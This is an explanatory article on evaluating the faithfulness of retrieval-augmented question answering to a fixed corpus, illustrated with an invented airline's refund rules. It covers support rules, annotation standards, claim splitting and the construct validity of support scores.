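# Measuring whether a language model's answers are faithful to a fixed set of documents

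## What it means for an answer to rest on a set of documents

A document-bound question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and answers it from a fixed set of documents, called the corpus. A hospital might run such a system over its treatment protocols, or a law firm over the papers of a single case. A large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, composes the answer. The model has also learned a great deal from its training text, so it can answer many questions without the corpus. Whoever runs the system therefore needs a way to measure how far its answers keep to the corpus.

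Most corpora are too long to give the model in full with every question, so a search step first selects some passages. Researchers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical setup in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and put the page's title at the start of each chunk. For every question, a word-matching formula called BM25 retrieved 30 chunks, a neural ranking model called ColBERT v2 reordered them, and the language model received the top five, about 500 tokens in total, along with the question. If the search misses the passage that settles the question, the model can decline to answer, or it can answer from memory, often without the reader being able to tell.

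### An invented airline

An invented airline will serve as the example throughout. Its corpus holds three documents:

- D1, the rules of 2023: passengers must claim refunds within 90 days.
- D2, which replaces D1 from March 2025: passengers must claim refunds within 60 days.
- D3: refunds go to the original card, and passengers can have vouchers on request.

A passenger asks about a flight that the airline cancelled in June 2025. The model answers, "You have 60 days to file. The money goes back to your original card within seven days, as EU law requires."

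D2 supports the 60 days and D3 supports the original card, but none of the three documents mentions how fast the airline pays. The seven-day rule is real, assuming the flight was due to leave from an EU airport. Under Articles 5 and 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004), an airline that cancels a flight must offer the passenger a choice between reimbursement within seven days and re-routing. The model most likely produced the rule from memory.

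The passenger learned something true and useful, and a system that left it out would have served that passenger worse. But the airline has a problem when its staff review the answer. They can trace the 60 days to D2 but can't trace the seven days to any document, so an invented figure of ten days would have looked the same to them.

A model's memory also goes out of date without anyone being able to see it. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an amendment to the Regulation was signed on 16 September 2026. Under the joint text (Council of the EU, 2026), the seven days run from the passenger's request, and the deadline can be extended to 30 days when an airport activates its contingency plan. The Council's revised version of that text delays the change until 12 months after the amendment enters into force. The old wording still applies to a flight from June 2025. For a later flight,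 the model's one-line summary of EU law could be wrong in some cases, and the airline could not correct it by editing a document, because the summary did not come from one.

For many questions, the documents are also the only authority. The airline's deadline can only be checked against its rules, and what a witness told the police can only be checked against the witness statement. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine are complex enough that readers struggle to verify an answer by simple fact-checking, which makes misplaced trust more harmful.

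### Truth, support and origin

People easily confuse three properties of an answer: whether it is true, whether the documents support it, and whether the model drew it from the documents. An answer is true if it matches the world. Support depends on the answer and the documents, so a careful reader can judge it by comparing the two. Whether the model drew the answer from the documents depends on the process inside the model, which that comparison alone cannot establish.

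Wallat and colleagues illustrate the last point with the question of Germany's capital. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. It may have used the document, or it may have known the answer from training and attached a matching document afterwards, and the output would be the same. Citation faithfulness means that the model really used the passage it cites, and testing it takes experiments on the model. An answer can also come from the documents without being supported by them. For example, a model could take its figures from D1 and D2, mix them up, and tell the passenger 75 days.

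Truth and support by themselves give four combinations, and the airline can supply an instance of each.

| Claim | True? | Supported by D1–D3? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds go to the original card. | Yes | Yes | D3 contains the rule, and the airline follows it. |
| EU law requires a refund within seven days. | Yes | No | The rule is in Article 8 of the Regulation; the corpus is silent on payment times. |
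| After 60 days you have no right to a refund. | No | Yes | It follows from D2, but Article 15 of the Regulation forbids airlines to limit their duties by contract. |
| The airline refunds cancelled flights only in vouchers. | No | No | D3 contradicts it, and the Regulation allows vouchers only with the passenger's signed agreement. |

The model's sentence, "You have 60 days to file", is close to the claim about losing the refund after 60 days. It is true as a report of the airline's own rule but probably false as a statement of the passenger's legal position, given the plain wording of Article 15. Evaluators therefore need a standard for judging "true", just as they do for "supported", and those who use both labels should write down which standard applies to each.

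Of the two unsupported claims, D3 contradicts the one about vouchers, whereas the corpus neither establishes nor contradicts the seven-day claim. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) expresses this difference in logical notation, where *D* ⊨ *c* means that the documents *D* establish the claim *c*. A claim is contradicted when *D* ⊨ not-*c*, and unsettled when neither *D* ⊨ *c* nor *D* ⊨ not-*c* holds. The documents cannot determine whether an unsettled claim is true, so anyone who treats "not in the source" as "false" will mislabel the seven-day claim.

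### Competing names

The literature has no agreed terms for these properties, and "faithfulness" is the least consistently used. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), a faithful text contains nothing that contradicts the given knowledge or that a reader could not verify from it, while "factuality" means not conflicting with established world knowledge. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses "faithfulness" to mean keeping to the role and question in the user's prompt, so an answer that misreads the question counts as a faithfulness error. Wallat and colleagues apply the word only to citations that had a causal effect on the answer, and note that earlier authors had used "answer faithfulness" for mere agreement between a statement and its cited document.

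These definitions give different results for the airline's answer. It is unfaithful under the definition in *Breaking the Trade-Off*, because nobody can verify the seven days from the corpus, but faithful under the one in *HalluScore*, because it addresses the passenger's question. Nobody can yet say whether it is faithful under the causal definition, because it cites no document and its wording would not reveal what the model had used.

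Two works can use the same wording but compare the answer with different things. *The Labeling Problem* counts an answer as unfaithful unless the reference supports every claim in it. A rule for a system that answers only from a set of documents could be worded the same way, but here the reference is a set of reference answers supplied with a dataset. These tend to be short, so a longer answer can be counted as unfaithful merely for adding correct detail.

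"Groundedness" has a similar problem. It usually refers to support from supplied sources, yet the QUIP-Score, one of the methods that Wallat and colleagues survey, measures grounding in the model's training data, which a document-bound answer should not draw on. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), such overlapping and inconsistent definitions make it harder to compare error rates between studies. That seems right, and it means that readers can't interpret a "faithfulness of 95%" without knowing what the scorers compared, and against what.

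From here on, a claim is supported if the documents contain it or if it follows from them under a stated rule. Partial support needs a separate rule. A claim is unsupported if the documents contradict it or leave it open. An answer is faithful if all its claims are supported, even if the documents are mistaken. An answer is correct if it is true or matches a trusted reference answer. The airline's answer is therefore unfaithful, though everything in it is correct if you read the 60 days as the airline's own rule.

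### From an answer to a score

Scoring begins with a rule for what counts as support and a set of test questions. The system answers the questions, and the evaluator splits each answer into claims that can be checked one at a time. A verifier then decides whether the documents support each claim. The verifier may be a specialised program or an LLM judge, which is a general language model instructed to check claims. Suppose the airline's answer splits into three claims, about the 60 days, the original card, and the seven days under EU law. The documents support two of them, so the support rate is 2/3. The answer fails under the strict answer score, which is the share of answers with no unsupported claim. The evaluator next compares the verifier's verdicts with human labels, deliberately changes answers and documents to see whether the score changes as it should, and corrects the final figure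 for the verifier's known errors.

### Construct validity

All of that produces a number, but we still need to show that the number measures support. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) recounts that the chief innovation in the committee's report was the term "construct validity". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a construct as "a theoretical quantity that cannot be directly measured", unlike a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure.

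Support is easier to inspect than personality, since anyone can open D2 and look for the 60 days. But nobody can directly observe how faithful a system is across every question passengers might ask. A support score estimates this from a sample, usually with a verifier that makes mistakes.

Cronbach and Meehl listed construct validity beside content validity and two criterion-oriented types, predictive and concurrent. Later writers tend to treat construct validity as the overarching concept and the others as kinds of evidence for it. Five kinds matter for a support score:

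- Content validity: the test questions and claims must cover what the system meets in use, including questions where D2 overrides D1 and questions that the corpus cannot answer.
- Convergent validity: scores from differently built methods, for instance an LLM judge and a separately trained classifier, should rise and fall together.
- Discriminant validity: the score should not simply follow some other property, such as the truth, length or fluency of the answers.
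- Criterion validity: the score must agree with an independent standard, most obviously the verdicts of careful people who check the same claims against the same documents.
- Consequential validity, a kind associated with the psychologist Samuel Messick: the effects of using the score must be acceptable, which they may not be if a team raises its support rate by having the system copy out passages and answer little else.

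Benchmark makers often don't show that their tests measure what they claim to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because the reviewers did not always agree. On the 46 papers that got a second review, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not describe the commercial tools many firms use to score their document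 systems.

Discriminant validity is likely to be the biggest problem for a support score. Kearns explains the idea with two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate no better with each other than with scores on a history quiz, there is little reason to believe that they measure mathematics in particular. Similarly, a support score might measure truth instead of support. For example, out of 100 claims, 90 might be true and supported, 6 false and unsupported, 3 true but unsupported, and 1 false but supported. A verifier that ignores the documents and approves every true claim would agree with the correct support labels on 96 of the 100 claims, and it would report a support rate of 93% when the real rate is 91%. But it would approve three of the nine unsupported claims because, like the seven-day rule, they are true.

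## Fixing the rule for support and choosing the test questions

Two careful readers can disagree about whether the airline's three documents support an answer. Suppose the model tells the June passenger, "You have two months to claim." One reader accepts this as a fair paraphrase of 60 days. Another counts two months from a date in June, gets 61 days, and objects that the passenger could file a day late. Both have read D2 correctly, but they are following different rules. Unless someone writes a rule down before the labelling starts, the score will partly depend on who labelled which claim.

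Published tests of verifiers have had this problem. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) pooled 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, each with a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models checked the statements. Where a model disagreed with the label and three LLM judges found its reasoning sound, the researchers inspected the example themselves. Of the 344 examples they inspected, 117 were mislabelled and 159 were ambiguous. These make up 6.7% and 9.1% of the whole set, and the true shares may be higher because nobody re-read the rest. A written rule could have decided many of the ambiguous cases, such as those involving a rounded number or a nickname that only some readers know. After the researchers corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small verifier trained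 for this task, fell from second place to fifth.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed hallucination benchmarks and concluded that scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks define labels, divide the text and compute results in largely the same way.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

A written rule usually starts from the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) standard, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Let *P* be the parts of the corpus that the system presents along with a sentence *s*. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*."

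The annotator first uses the context to restate the sentence so that it makes sense by itself. "You have 60 days to file" becomes "A passenger whose flight this airline cancelled in June 2025 has 60 days to claim a refund." The annotator then checks whether it is true that "According to D2, a passenger whose flight this airline cancelled in June 2025 has 60 days to claim a refund", which it is. The restatement includes the date because the same words about a flight in 2024 would need support from D1. If the meaning is unclear even in context, the sentence fails.

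Rashkin and colleagues first showed annotators the output without the source and asked whether they could understand all of it, because annotators who can see the source tend to fill in what the output leaves vague. The annotators then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. One unsupported detail was enough for a "no". Five people judged each item, and their agreement on the support question ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets, where 0 is again chance. Their agreement with two of the researchers, who acted as experts on two of the datasets, was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. The experts were stricter. In one case the annotators accepted an answer about a charity that John Mayer founded, although the sentence about its founding named only "mayer".

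A support rule should pass far more answers from a model that can see the source document than from one that can't. In this study, whose models are long obsolete, about 88% of understandable answers passed when the model could see the document, compared with 22% to 25% for a model trained for the same task that could not see it. The study also gives a reason not to use human-written reference answers as a stand-in for support, because only 15.6% of them passed in one dataset of conversations about Wikipedia topics.

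AIS leaves many decisions to the evaluator. For example, the terms "generic hearer" and "a chosen level of confidence" don't determine how an annotator should treat "two months".

### Inference and common knowledge

AIS allows some reasoning. If a document gives George Harrison's birth date and the month his first solo album came out, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even if it never states his age. Other rules are stricter or looser. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tell their LLM judges to treat a sentence as unsupported unless they find "straightforward, indisputable evidence" for it. *RankJudge* (2026) accepts reasonable inferences and combinations of several statements. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) goes further and accepts partial support and general claims for which the document gives only a specific instance.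 Taken literally, the second allowance would let "penguins cannot fly" support "no birds can fly".

The wording of the instructions affects the judge's verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tested several sets of instructions on answers that people had already labelled as grounded or ungrounded. With the strict wording, GPT-4o approved 32% of the ungrounded answers, compared with 53% under similar instructions that didn't demand strictness. But it also rejected more of the grounded answers, 17% instead of 12%.

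A strict rule makes verdicts easy to check, since the annotator can point to the words. But it penalises a system for useful work such as combining two documents, which is often what people want from a document system. A sensible middle course is to accept an inference, including arithmetic, if the documents contain every premise. A missing premise can be easy to overlook. Suppose the airline cancelled a flight on 10 June 2025 and the model answers, "You have until 9 August." That date is 60 days later, but D2 doesn't specify when the 60 days begin, so the model has added a premise.

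The same problem arises with common knowledge. A total ban is impossible, because nobody can apply D2 without knowing that June comes after March. Jacovi and colleagues allow world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial", which still leaves room for argument. Rashkin and colleagues mention a document that lists the running times of three films. To judge whether it supports a claim about the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy. A loose allowance would be a serious mistake for the airline, because an aviation lawyer might well regard the EU's seven-day rule as common knowledge and pass the claim that the documents can't support. It seems better to allow knowledge of language, the calendar and well-known names, and to exclude facts about the subject that the corpus covers.

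### FaithBench and the grey area

Readers often welcome an unsupported addition if it is true. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, made room for this by giving such additions a label of their own. Their annotators checked summaries of short passages and marked every doubtful stretch of text with one of three labels:

- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is an error. An example is "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.
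- Benign: the passage doesn't support it, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning does, so a reader would accept it. An example is adding "Joe" to a passage that mentions only President Biden.
- Unwanted: the passage contradicts it, or it is neither in the passage, nor inferable from it, nor factual.

Text with no mark counted as consistent. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries by ten models. At least two annotators read each summary, first alone and then in discussion. Each summary received the worst label that an annotator had given to any part of it. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. Agreement fell to 0.58 when benign counted as consistent and questionable was a third class.

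Counting the grey labels as errors also changed how the models ranked. When only unwanted text counted as an error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten, with errors in 49% of its summaries. When questionable and benign text in the same summaries counted too, it had errors in 84% and tied for seventh.

The detector results are also historical. The 12 detectors that Bao and colleagues tested in 2024 had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The team deliberately picked passages on which popular detectors disagreed, so the figures describe hard cases rather than everyday ones. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) later reported 68.8% for the best judge without examples, and 84.0% for a judge that also saw nine other summaries of the same article with their human labels. Part of that gain comes from an easier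 test, which left out the 151 of 750 summaries labelled questionable or benign. On those summaries, the judge rejected 38 of the 67 questionable ones and 34 of the 84 benign ones, which is not far from random guessing.

When a system must answer only from its documents, "benign" can be a useful note on an unsupported claim, but the claim still counts as unsupported. An annotator would need to know EU law to tell that the seven-day rule is benign and an invented ten-day rule is unwanted. A score that doesn't penalize benign additions therefore measures truth as well as support.

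### Partial support, contradiction and silence

Some claims have only partial support. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, grades support as 0 for none, 1 for partial and 2 for full. A grade of 1 often means the claim should have been split, as with "The money goes to your original card within seven days", which contains two claims, only one of them supported. But a single claim can also be partly supported. D3 supports "Whoever paid for the ticket can have a voucher on request" for passengers, but not for a parent or employer who bought the ticket for someone else. With a separate label for partial support, the evaluator can record such cases and still count them as unsupported afterwards.

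It also helps to separate contradicted claims from claims that the documents leave open. AIS uses only yes and no labels, and Seo and colleagues merge the two kinds of failure into one label. Two labels are easier to agree on and are enough for a support rate. But a contradicted claim suggests that the model misread a passage or was given an outdated one, whereas a claim left open suggests that it used memory or that the corpus has a gap. The airline would fix these problems in different ways. Labellers can easily merge the two classes later, but they would have to repeat the labelling to separate them. Jacovi and colleagues also have a label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings, which would otherwise distort the count.

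### Documents that disagree

D1 gives passengers 90 days and D2 gives them 60. *From Evidence to Judgment* has its judge ignore conflicts and look only for support, so "90 days" stays supported as long as D1 remains in the corpus. That rule may be reasonable for listing every document that backs a claim, but it is bad for an airline's passengers.

The right treatment depends on why the documents conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) had people label web search results by type of conflict, and they found 115 cases of conflicting opinions and 62 of outdated information. The types also include misinformation, where one source is wrong, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same types. If a document is out of date, the answer should follow the version in force on the relevant date. If research papers disagree, none should take precedence by default, and a faithful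 answer reports the disagreement or names the paper it follows. For plain errors, the owner of the corpus needs to rank the documents by authority.

A very small difference between documents can change the verdict. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) uses a dataset that pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One revision gave 40,625, which supports the claim, and another gave 40,627, which contradicts it. Of the 2,000 test claims, 1,196 had both supporting and contradicting passages. The dataset's makers sought out such pairs, so this proportion doesn't show how common conflicts are elsewhere, but any company that keeps old versions of its manuals has some.

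Even the rule that the newer document wins needs more detail. D2 replaces D1 from March 2025, but that could refer to the date of the cancellation or the date of the claim. A passenger whose February flight was cancelled and who claims in April has 90 days on one reading and 60 on the other. Someone at the airline has to decide which date counts, because an evaluator would only be guessing.

### Retrieved passages or the whole corpus

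Suppose the search step returns only D1 and the model tells the June passenger, "You have 90 days." The answer passes when judged against the retrieved passages, because D1 gives 90 days, but fails against the whole corpus, because D2 had replaced D1 by then. The error came from the search step, which missed D2. The first standard measures how faithfully the model uses the passages it receives, while the second measures the search step and the model together, which is what matters to the passenger.

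The verdicts can also differ the other way round. If the search returns only D2 and the model adds that the money goes to the original card, the passages don't support the addition, but D3 does. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) report figures that suggest this is common. They wrote questions about company filings and had GPT-5 Mini answer them using nine search methods. On average, the search found all the necessary evidence for 42.5% of the questions, yet 55.9% of the answers were correct. At least 13 in 100 answers were therefore correct without complete evidence. Many of them would probably pass against the corpus and fail, at least in part, against the passages.

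Judging against the whole corpus takes more work. A person can read all of three documents, but with 10,000 the verifier needs its own search. "Unsettled" then means only that this search found nothing. Jenkins and Cardei warn that when the search misses the real evidence, their method may still return a confident verdict based on irrelevant passages. The verifier's search should differ from the system's, or both may miss the same document.

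Sometimes a good answer states what the documents omit. If a passenger asks how fast the airline pays, for example, a good answer is "Our rules don't give a payment time." *RankJudge* has its judge skip such claims unless the text contradicts them, arguing that absence can't be verified claim by claim. That is fair if the judge has only a few passages, but a judge with the whole corpus can check these claims, and a system that answers only from the documents will make them often.

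If the budget allows, evaluators should record a verdict for each claim against the passages and another against the corpus. If a claim passes against the passages but fails against the corpus, the search step is the likely source of the error.

### Choosing the questions

A rule can only be as informative as the questions that exercise it. Jacovi and colleagues excluded questions that needed mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge, which avoids many disputes about inference but also leaves open how a system handles them. For the airline, the set should contain at least these kinds:

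- Questions that one document answers: "Where does my refund go?"
- Questions that need several documents: "How long do I have to claim for a flight in June 2025, and can I have a voucher?"
- Questions on which an old document and a new one differ.
- Questions that the corpus can't answer. The model may know a plausible answer to "How fast will you pay?", but to "Which bank handles your refunds?" it could only invent one. The first tempts it to use memory and the second to make something up.
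- Questions with a false premise: "Why did you cut the deadline to 30 days?"

Someone must check which kind each question is. *GRACE* (2026) counts a question as grounded only if the passage alone contains everything needed to verify the correct answer.

In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) show how to produce such questions in bulk. Their program takes a Wikipedia sentence that cites a source, checks that the source supports it, and turns it into a small graph of linked facts. It then hides one item in the graph to make a question with a single answer, joins two graphs to make a question that takes two steps, or alters a name or date to make a question with a false premise. The program wrote 1,838 questions for about $18. People checked a sample of 200 and found that 94.5% were sound and most of the rest were badly worded. The grading includes a "not attempted" verdict, so a refusal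 isn't treated as a wrong answer. Another safeguard is to use invented or altered documents, so that the model can't answer correctly from memory.

Real corpora also contain repeated facts. Cho and Lee measured the share of facts that also appear in another passage and found it was 63.2% in filings from six technology companies, 49.7% in patents and 25.1% in US law, compared with 1.4% in a Wikipedia collection of the kind most benchmarks use. If the answer key names one passage as the evidence, a system loses marks for finding an equivalent passage. Cho and Lee therefore break the documents into single facts, use a similarity search and a language model to find matching facts, and accept any passage that contains the fact.

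Similar passages also make the search harder. Cho and Lee wrote questions that needed between one and four facts and counted how often the top ten passages contained all of them. On the filings, one of the strongest search models found every needed fact for 90.1% of one-fact questions but only 8.5% of four-fact questions. On Wikipedia, it did so for 66.4% of four-fact questions. They attribute the drop to near-copies of one fact filling the top ten and crowding out the others. They admit that some of the four-fact questions read like lists, so the drop may be smaller for questions that people really ask. But a system tested only on Wikipedia could do much worse on a company's own files. In the airline's case, the near-copies might include a help page that still gives the old 90 days.

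Results should appear separately for each kind of question, because the overall score depends on the mix. A system that scores 90% on one-document questions and 40% on the rest gets 80% overall if four-fifths of the questions are one-document questions, and 65% if half are.

### A written rule for the airline

A first draft of any rule will miss cases. Rashkin and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 to 100 items in which annotators justified every verdict in writing, and they later added recurring hard cases to the guidelines. After a similar pilot, and once its staff have confirmed that the cancellation date decides between D1 and D2, the airline might settle on this:

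1. Read each claim in context, with its date, and ask whether "According to the airline's documents, ..." holds. Skip greetings and the like.
2. Accept inference and arithmetic only if the documents contain every premise.
3. Use outside knowledge of language, the calendar and well-known names, but not of law or airline practice.
4. Require deadlines and amounts to match exactly.
5. Apply D2 to flights cancelled from March 2025 and D1 to earlier ones.
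6. Label each claim supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsettled. Only "supported" counts as support.
7. Give one verdict against the retrieved passages, applying rule 5 only if both versions are among them, and one against the whole corpus.

For a flight cancelled on 10 June 2025, with only D1 retrieved, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Claim | Against D1 alone | Against the whole corpus |
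|---|---|---|
| You have 90 days to claim. | Supported | Contradicted by D2 |
| You have 60 days to claim. | Contradicted | Supported by D2 |
| You have two months to claim. | Contradicted | Contradicted by D2, since two months from June is 61 days |
| You have until 9 August to claim. | Unsettled | Unsettled, since no document fixes the first day |
| The money goes to your original card. | Unsettled | Supported by D3 |
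| EU law requires payment within seven days. | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Whoever paid for the ticket can have a voucher on request. | Unsettled | Partly supported by D3 |
| The airline's documents give no payment time. | Unsettled, since D1 is only part of the corpus | Supported |

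## Splitting an answer into claims

The airline's rule gives one verdict per claim, but one sentence in a model's answer often holds several claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies that ChatGPT wrote. In 40% of the sentences, some facts had support and others didn't. An evaluator who gives such a sentence a single verdict must either fail all of it or call it partially supported, a label that Min and colleagues considered too subjective. If the evaluator splits the sentence, each fact gets its own verdict and a reviewer can see where the error is.

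### One answer, three scores

The airline's model answered, "You have 60 days to file. The money goes back to your original card within seven days, as EU law requires." An evaluator can divide this in at least three ways:

| Division | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sentence | The first sentence | The second sentence | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Legal statement kept whole | 60 days to file; refund to the original card | EU law requires payment within seven days | 2 of 3 (67%) |
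| Fully split | 60 days to file; refund to the original card | The money arrives within seven days; EU law requires payment within seven days | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The answer, the documents and the rule for support are the same in every row, so the 17-point difference comes from the splitter. The two scores of 50% have different causes. Scoring by sentence gives no credit for the supported claim about the card, while the full split counts the seven days twice.

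One argument for the full split is that one seven-day claim could be true without the other, since an airline can break the law by paying late. Keeping the legal statement whole still seems better here, because a reviewer would fix both claims with a single edit. The airline should write down its decision and apply it to every system it compares.

The strict answer score depends less on how the answer is split. With a perfect verifier and a splitter that loses nothing, the answer fails under all three divisions because each contains at least one unsupported claim.

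### The steps

Evaluators usually prompt a language model to split the answer. The model first picks out the sentences that assert something checkable, which excludes "I'm sorry about your flight." A statement should count as checkable if it could be true or false, whether or not the corpus covers it. If the splitter discarded everything that the airline's documents don't mention, the seven-day claim would never reach the verifier, and the support rate would be 2 of 2.

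The next step is to resolve pronouns and restore missing context, as an annotator does under the AIS standard. The splitter should take this context only from the question and the answer. If its input also includes D2, it may add details that are not in the answer.

It's hard to tell how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of John Smith, who defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but a search might find Smith opposing rules for AI, and the verifier would then reject the claim. They suggest writing a second version with as much context as possible, finding evidence for each version separately, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdict changes, the missing context matters. It can also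 matter when both versions pass, because the shorter one may have passed on evidence about something else, which would lead anyone tracing the answer to its source to the wrong document.

The splitter then divides compound statements. "The refund goes to your card, and you can ask for a voucher" becomes two claims. A condition has to stay with its statement, because "If your flight was cancelled before March 2025, you have 90 days" has a different meaning without the condition. A word like "because" adds another claim. Suppose the model writes, "You can have a voucher because you claimed within 60 days." The documents may support both halves, but D3 doesn't make vouchers depend on the deadline. If the splitter returns only the halves, checking them won't reveal the error.

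Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits easily into one claim per state. But someone could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". For this reason, and because smaller claims hadn't reliably improved fact-checking, they left claim size out of their criteria for a good splitter.

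Finally, the splitter has to decide whether to keep or drop each hedge. Suppose a law firm's system writes, "The witness said she thought the car was red." Without the hedge, this becomes "The car was red", which a witness statement may not establish. Other hedges only soften the tone, so "I believe you have 60 days" can safely become "You have 60 days". A workable rule is to keep a hedge whenever removing it would change what the documents have to show. Under this rule, "The money will probably arrive within seven days" keeps its "probably", but the claim is still unsettled because the airline's documents don't show that arrival within seven days is even likely.

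### From FActScore to CREDENCE

Min and colleagues tested FActScore on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. A language model proposed the facts in each biography and annotators corrected them. Other annotators then labelled each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant. For an answer *y*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = supported facts in *y* / all facts in *y*,

averaged over the answers in which the model didn't decline. Irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator, so they lowered the score. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The human work cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, whose estimates had an error of less than 2%.

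The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies roughly meet these assumptions. The airline's corpus violates the last one because D1 and D2 give different deadlines.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, pointed out that FActScore's prompt works poorly on other kinds of text. The prompt leaves pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", and extracts opinions and fiction along with facts. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The splitter processes one sentence at a time and is given up to three sentences before it and one after as context.

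Three people compared the claims VeriScore extracted from 120 texts with those extracted by SAFE, an earlier method that adapted FActScore's prompt. They preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison favoured VeriScore somewhat, because the raters had to choose the list with the least unverifiable content and the researchers had left out SAFE's last step, which filters out irrelevant claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

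Metropolitansky and Larson's own splitter, Claimify, adds a step to handle ambiguity. A language model judges whether readers would probably agree on what a sentence means in context. If so, the model rewrites the sentence clearly; otherwise, it drops the sentence. Claimify also puts inferred context in square brackets so a reviewer can see which words it added.

The researchers compared four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, running all of them on GPT-4o. One of the four, DnD, splits a sentence and adds context in a single prompt. An LLM judge graded the output, and they checked samples of its grades by hand.

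| Splitter | Claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

The number of claims varies almost fourfold, so the denominator of a support rate depends heavily on the splitter. VeriScore rarely misstates the answer but misses nearly half of the checkable details, any of which might be unsupported. Claimify has the best balance, although the test used one dataset and criteria that its designers chose.

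Claimify leaves a sentence out of the count if its meaning stays unclear, whereas the AIS standard marks it as a failure. Leaving these sentences out is risky when evaluating a document system, because a model could improve its score by being vague. Evaluators who use Claimify should report how many sentences it dropped.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) checks the claims after the split. A grammar parser looks for claims that still contain two statements, a second check looks for missing names and numbers, and a similarity measure finds duplicates. Simple rules then repair the faults, and if that fails, the language model gets one more attempt. For example, a sentence about Albert Einstein produces the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", and the repair step replaces "He" with his name.

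On one test set, these repairs cut the share of claims that still held two statements from 8.7% to 2.2% with the small model Qwen3-8B. But Tran and colleagues built that test set with the same splitting logic as their repair rules. On sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the share fell only from 6.6% to 5.3%, which is probably closer to what other users would see. In about 4% of cases on the first test set, the language model's extra attempt joined statements that had been separate.

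CREDENCE also has two gaps that matter for documents with deadlines and conditions. A date passes the check if it appears in any claim, even if it is missing from another claim that needs it. The prompt also has the model split "A because B" into A and B, so whether B is the reason for A is never checked.

### Characteristic errors

The airline's answer can illustrate most of the ways a splitter goes wrong. Every row except the first starts from the division that scores 2 of 3.

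| Error | What the splitter returns | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost qualifier | "You have 90 days", from "For flights cancelled before March 2025, you have 90 days" | A supported claim counts as contradicted |
| Claim the answer never made | An extra claim, "The airline will email you when it has paid" | 2 of 3 becomes 2 of 4 |
| Context from the splitter's own knowledge | "The refund goes to your original card, as the card networks require" | 2 of 3 becomes 1 of 3 |
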